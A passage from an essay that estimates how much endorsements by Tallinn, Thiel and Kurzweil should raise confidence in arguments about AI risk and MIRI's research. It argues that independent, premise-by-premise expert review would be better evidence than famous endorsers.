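We therefore can't simply add up good scores, just as we can't simply add up good answers to Walton's questions. Kurzweil had three good scores, but they did not make his support evidence for Friendliness theory.

Partial failures weaken the evidence much less. If the stranger were a weaker judge, convinced by 40% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, her endorsement would still bring the reader's confidence to 31%. If she were also 20% likely to endorse for other reasons, it would bring it to 27%. Tallinn's endorsement is probably in this range. Suppose he had the weaker judge's chances of being convinced, since his search could miss a flaw, and a 10% chance of supporting the argument for other reasons. He would then be about 1.6 times as likely to endorse a sound argument as an unsound one, and his endorsement would bring the reader's confidence to 29%. By a similar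 rough estimate, Thiel's gifts brought it only to 21%. But Tallinn's figure applies to the argument that AI is dangerous, which he had tested, and not to the institute's research, which he said he knew little about.

An organisation that wants better evidence can arrange most of these conditions itself. It can choose competent reviewers who don't depend on it, ask each of them about each premise separately before they see one another's answers, and promise beforehand to publish every reply. Open Philanthropy's reviews came fairly close to this, but they assessed MIRI's papers rather than the claim that a superintelligence will have the wrong goals. The same procedure would work for that claim, and a few favourable replies would be better evidence for it than a long list of famous endorsers.
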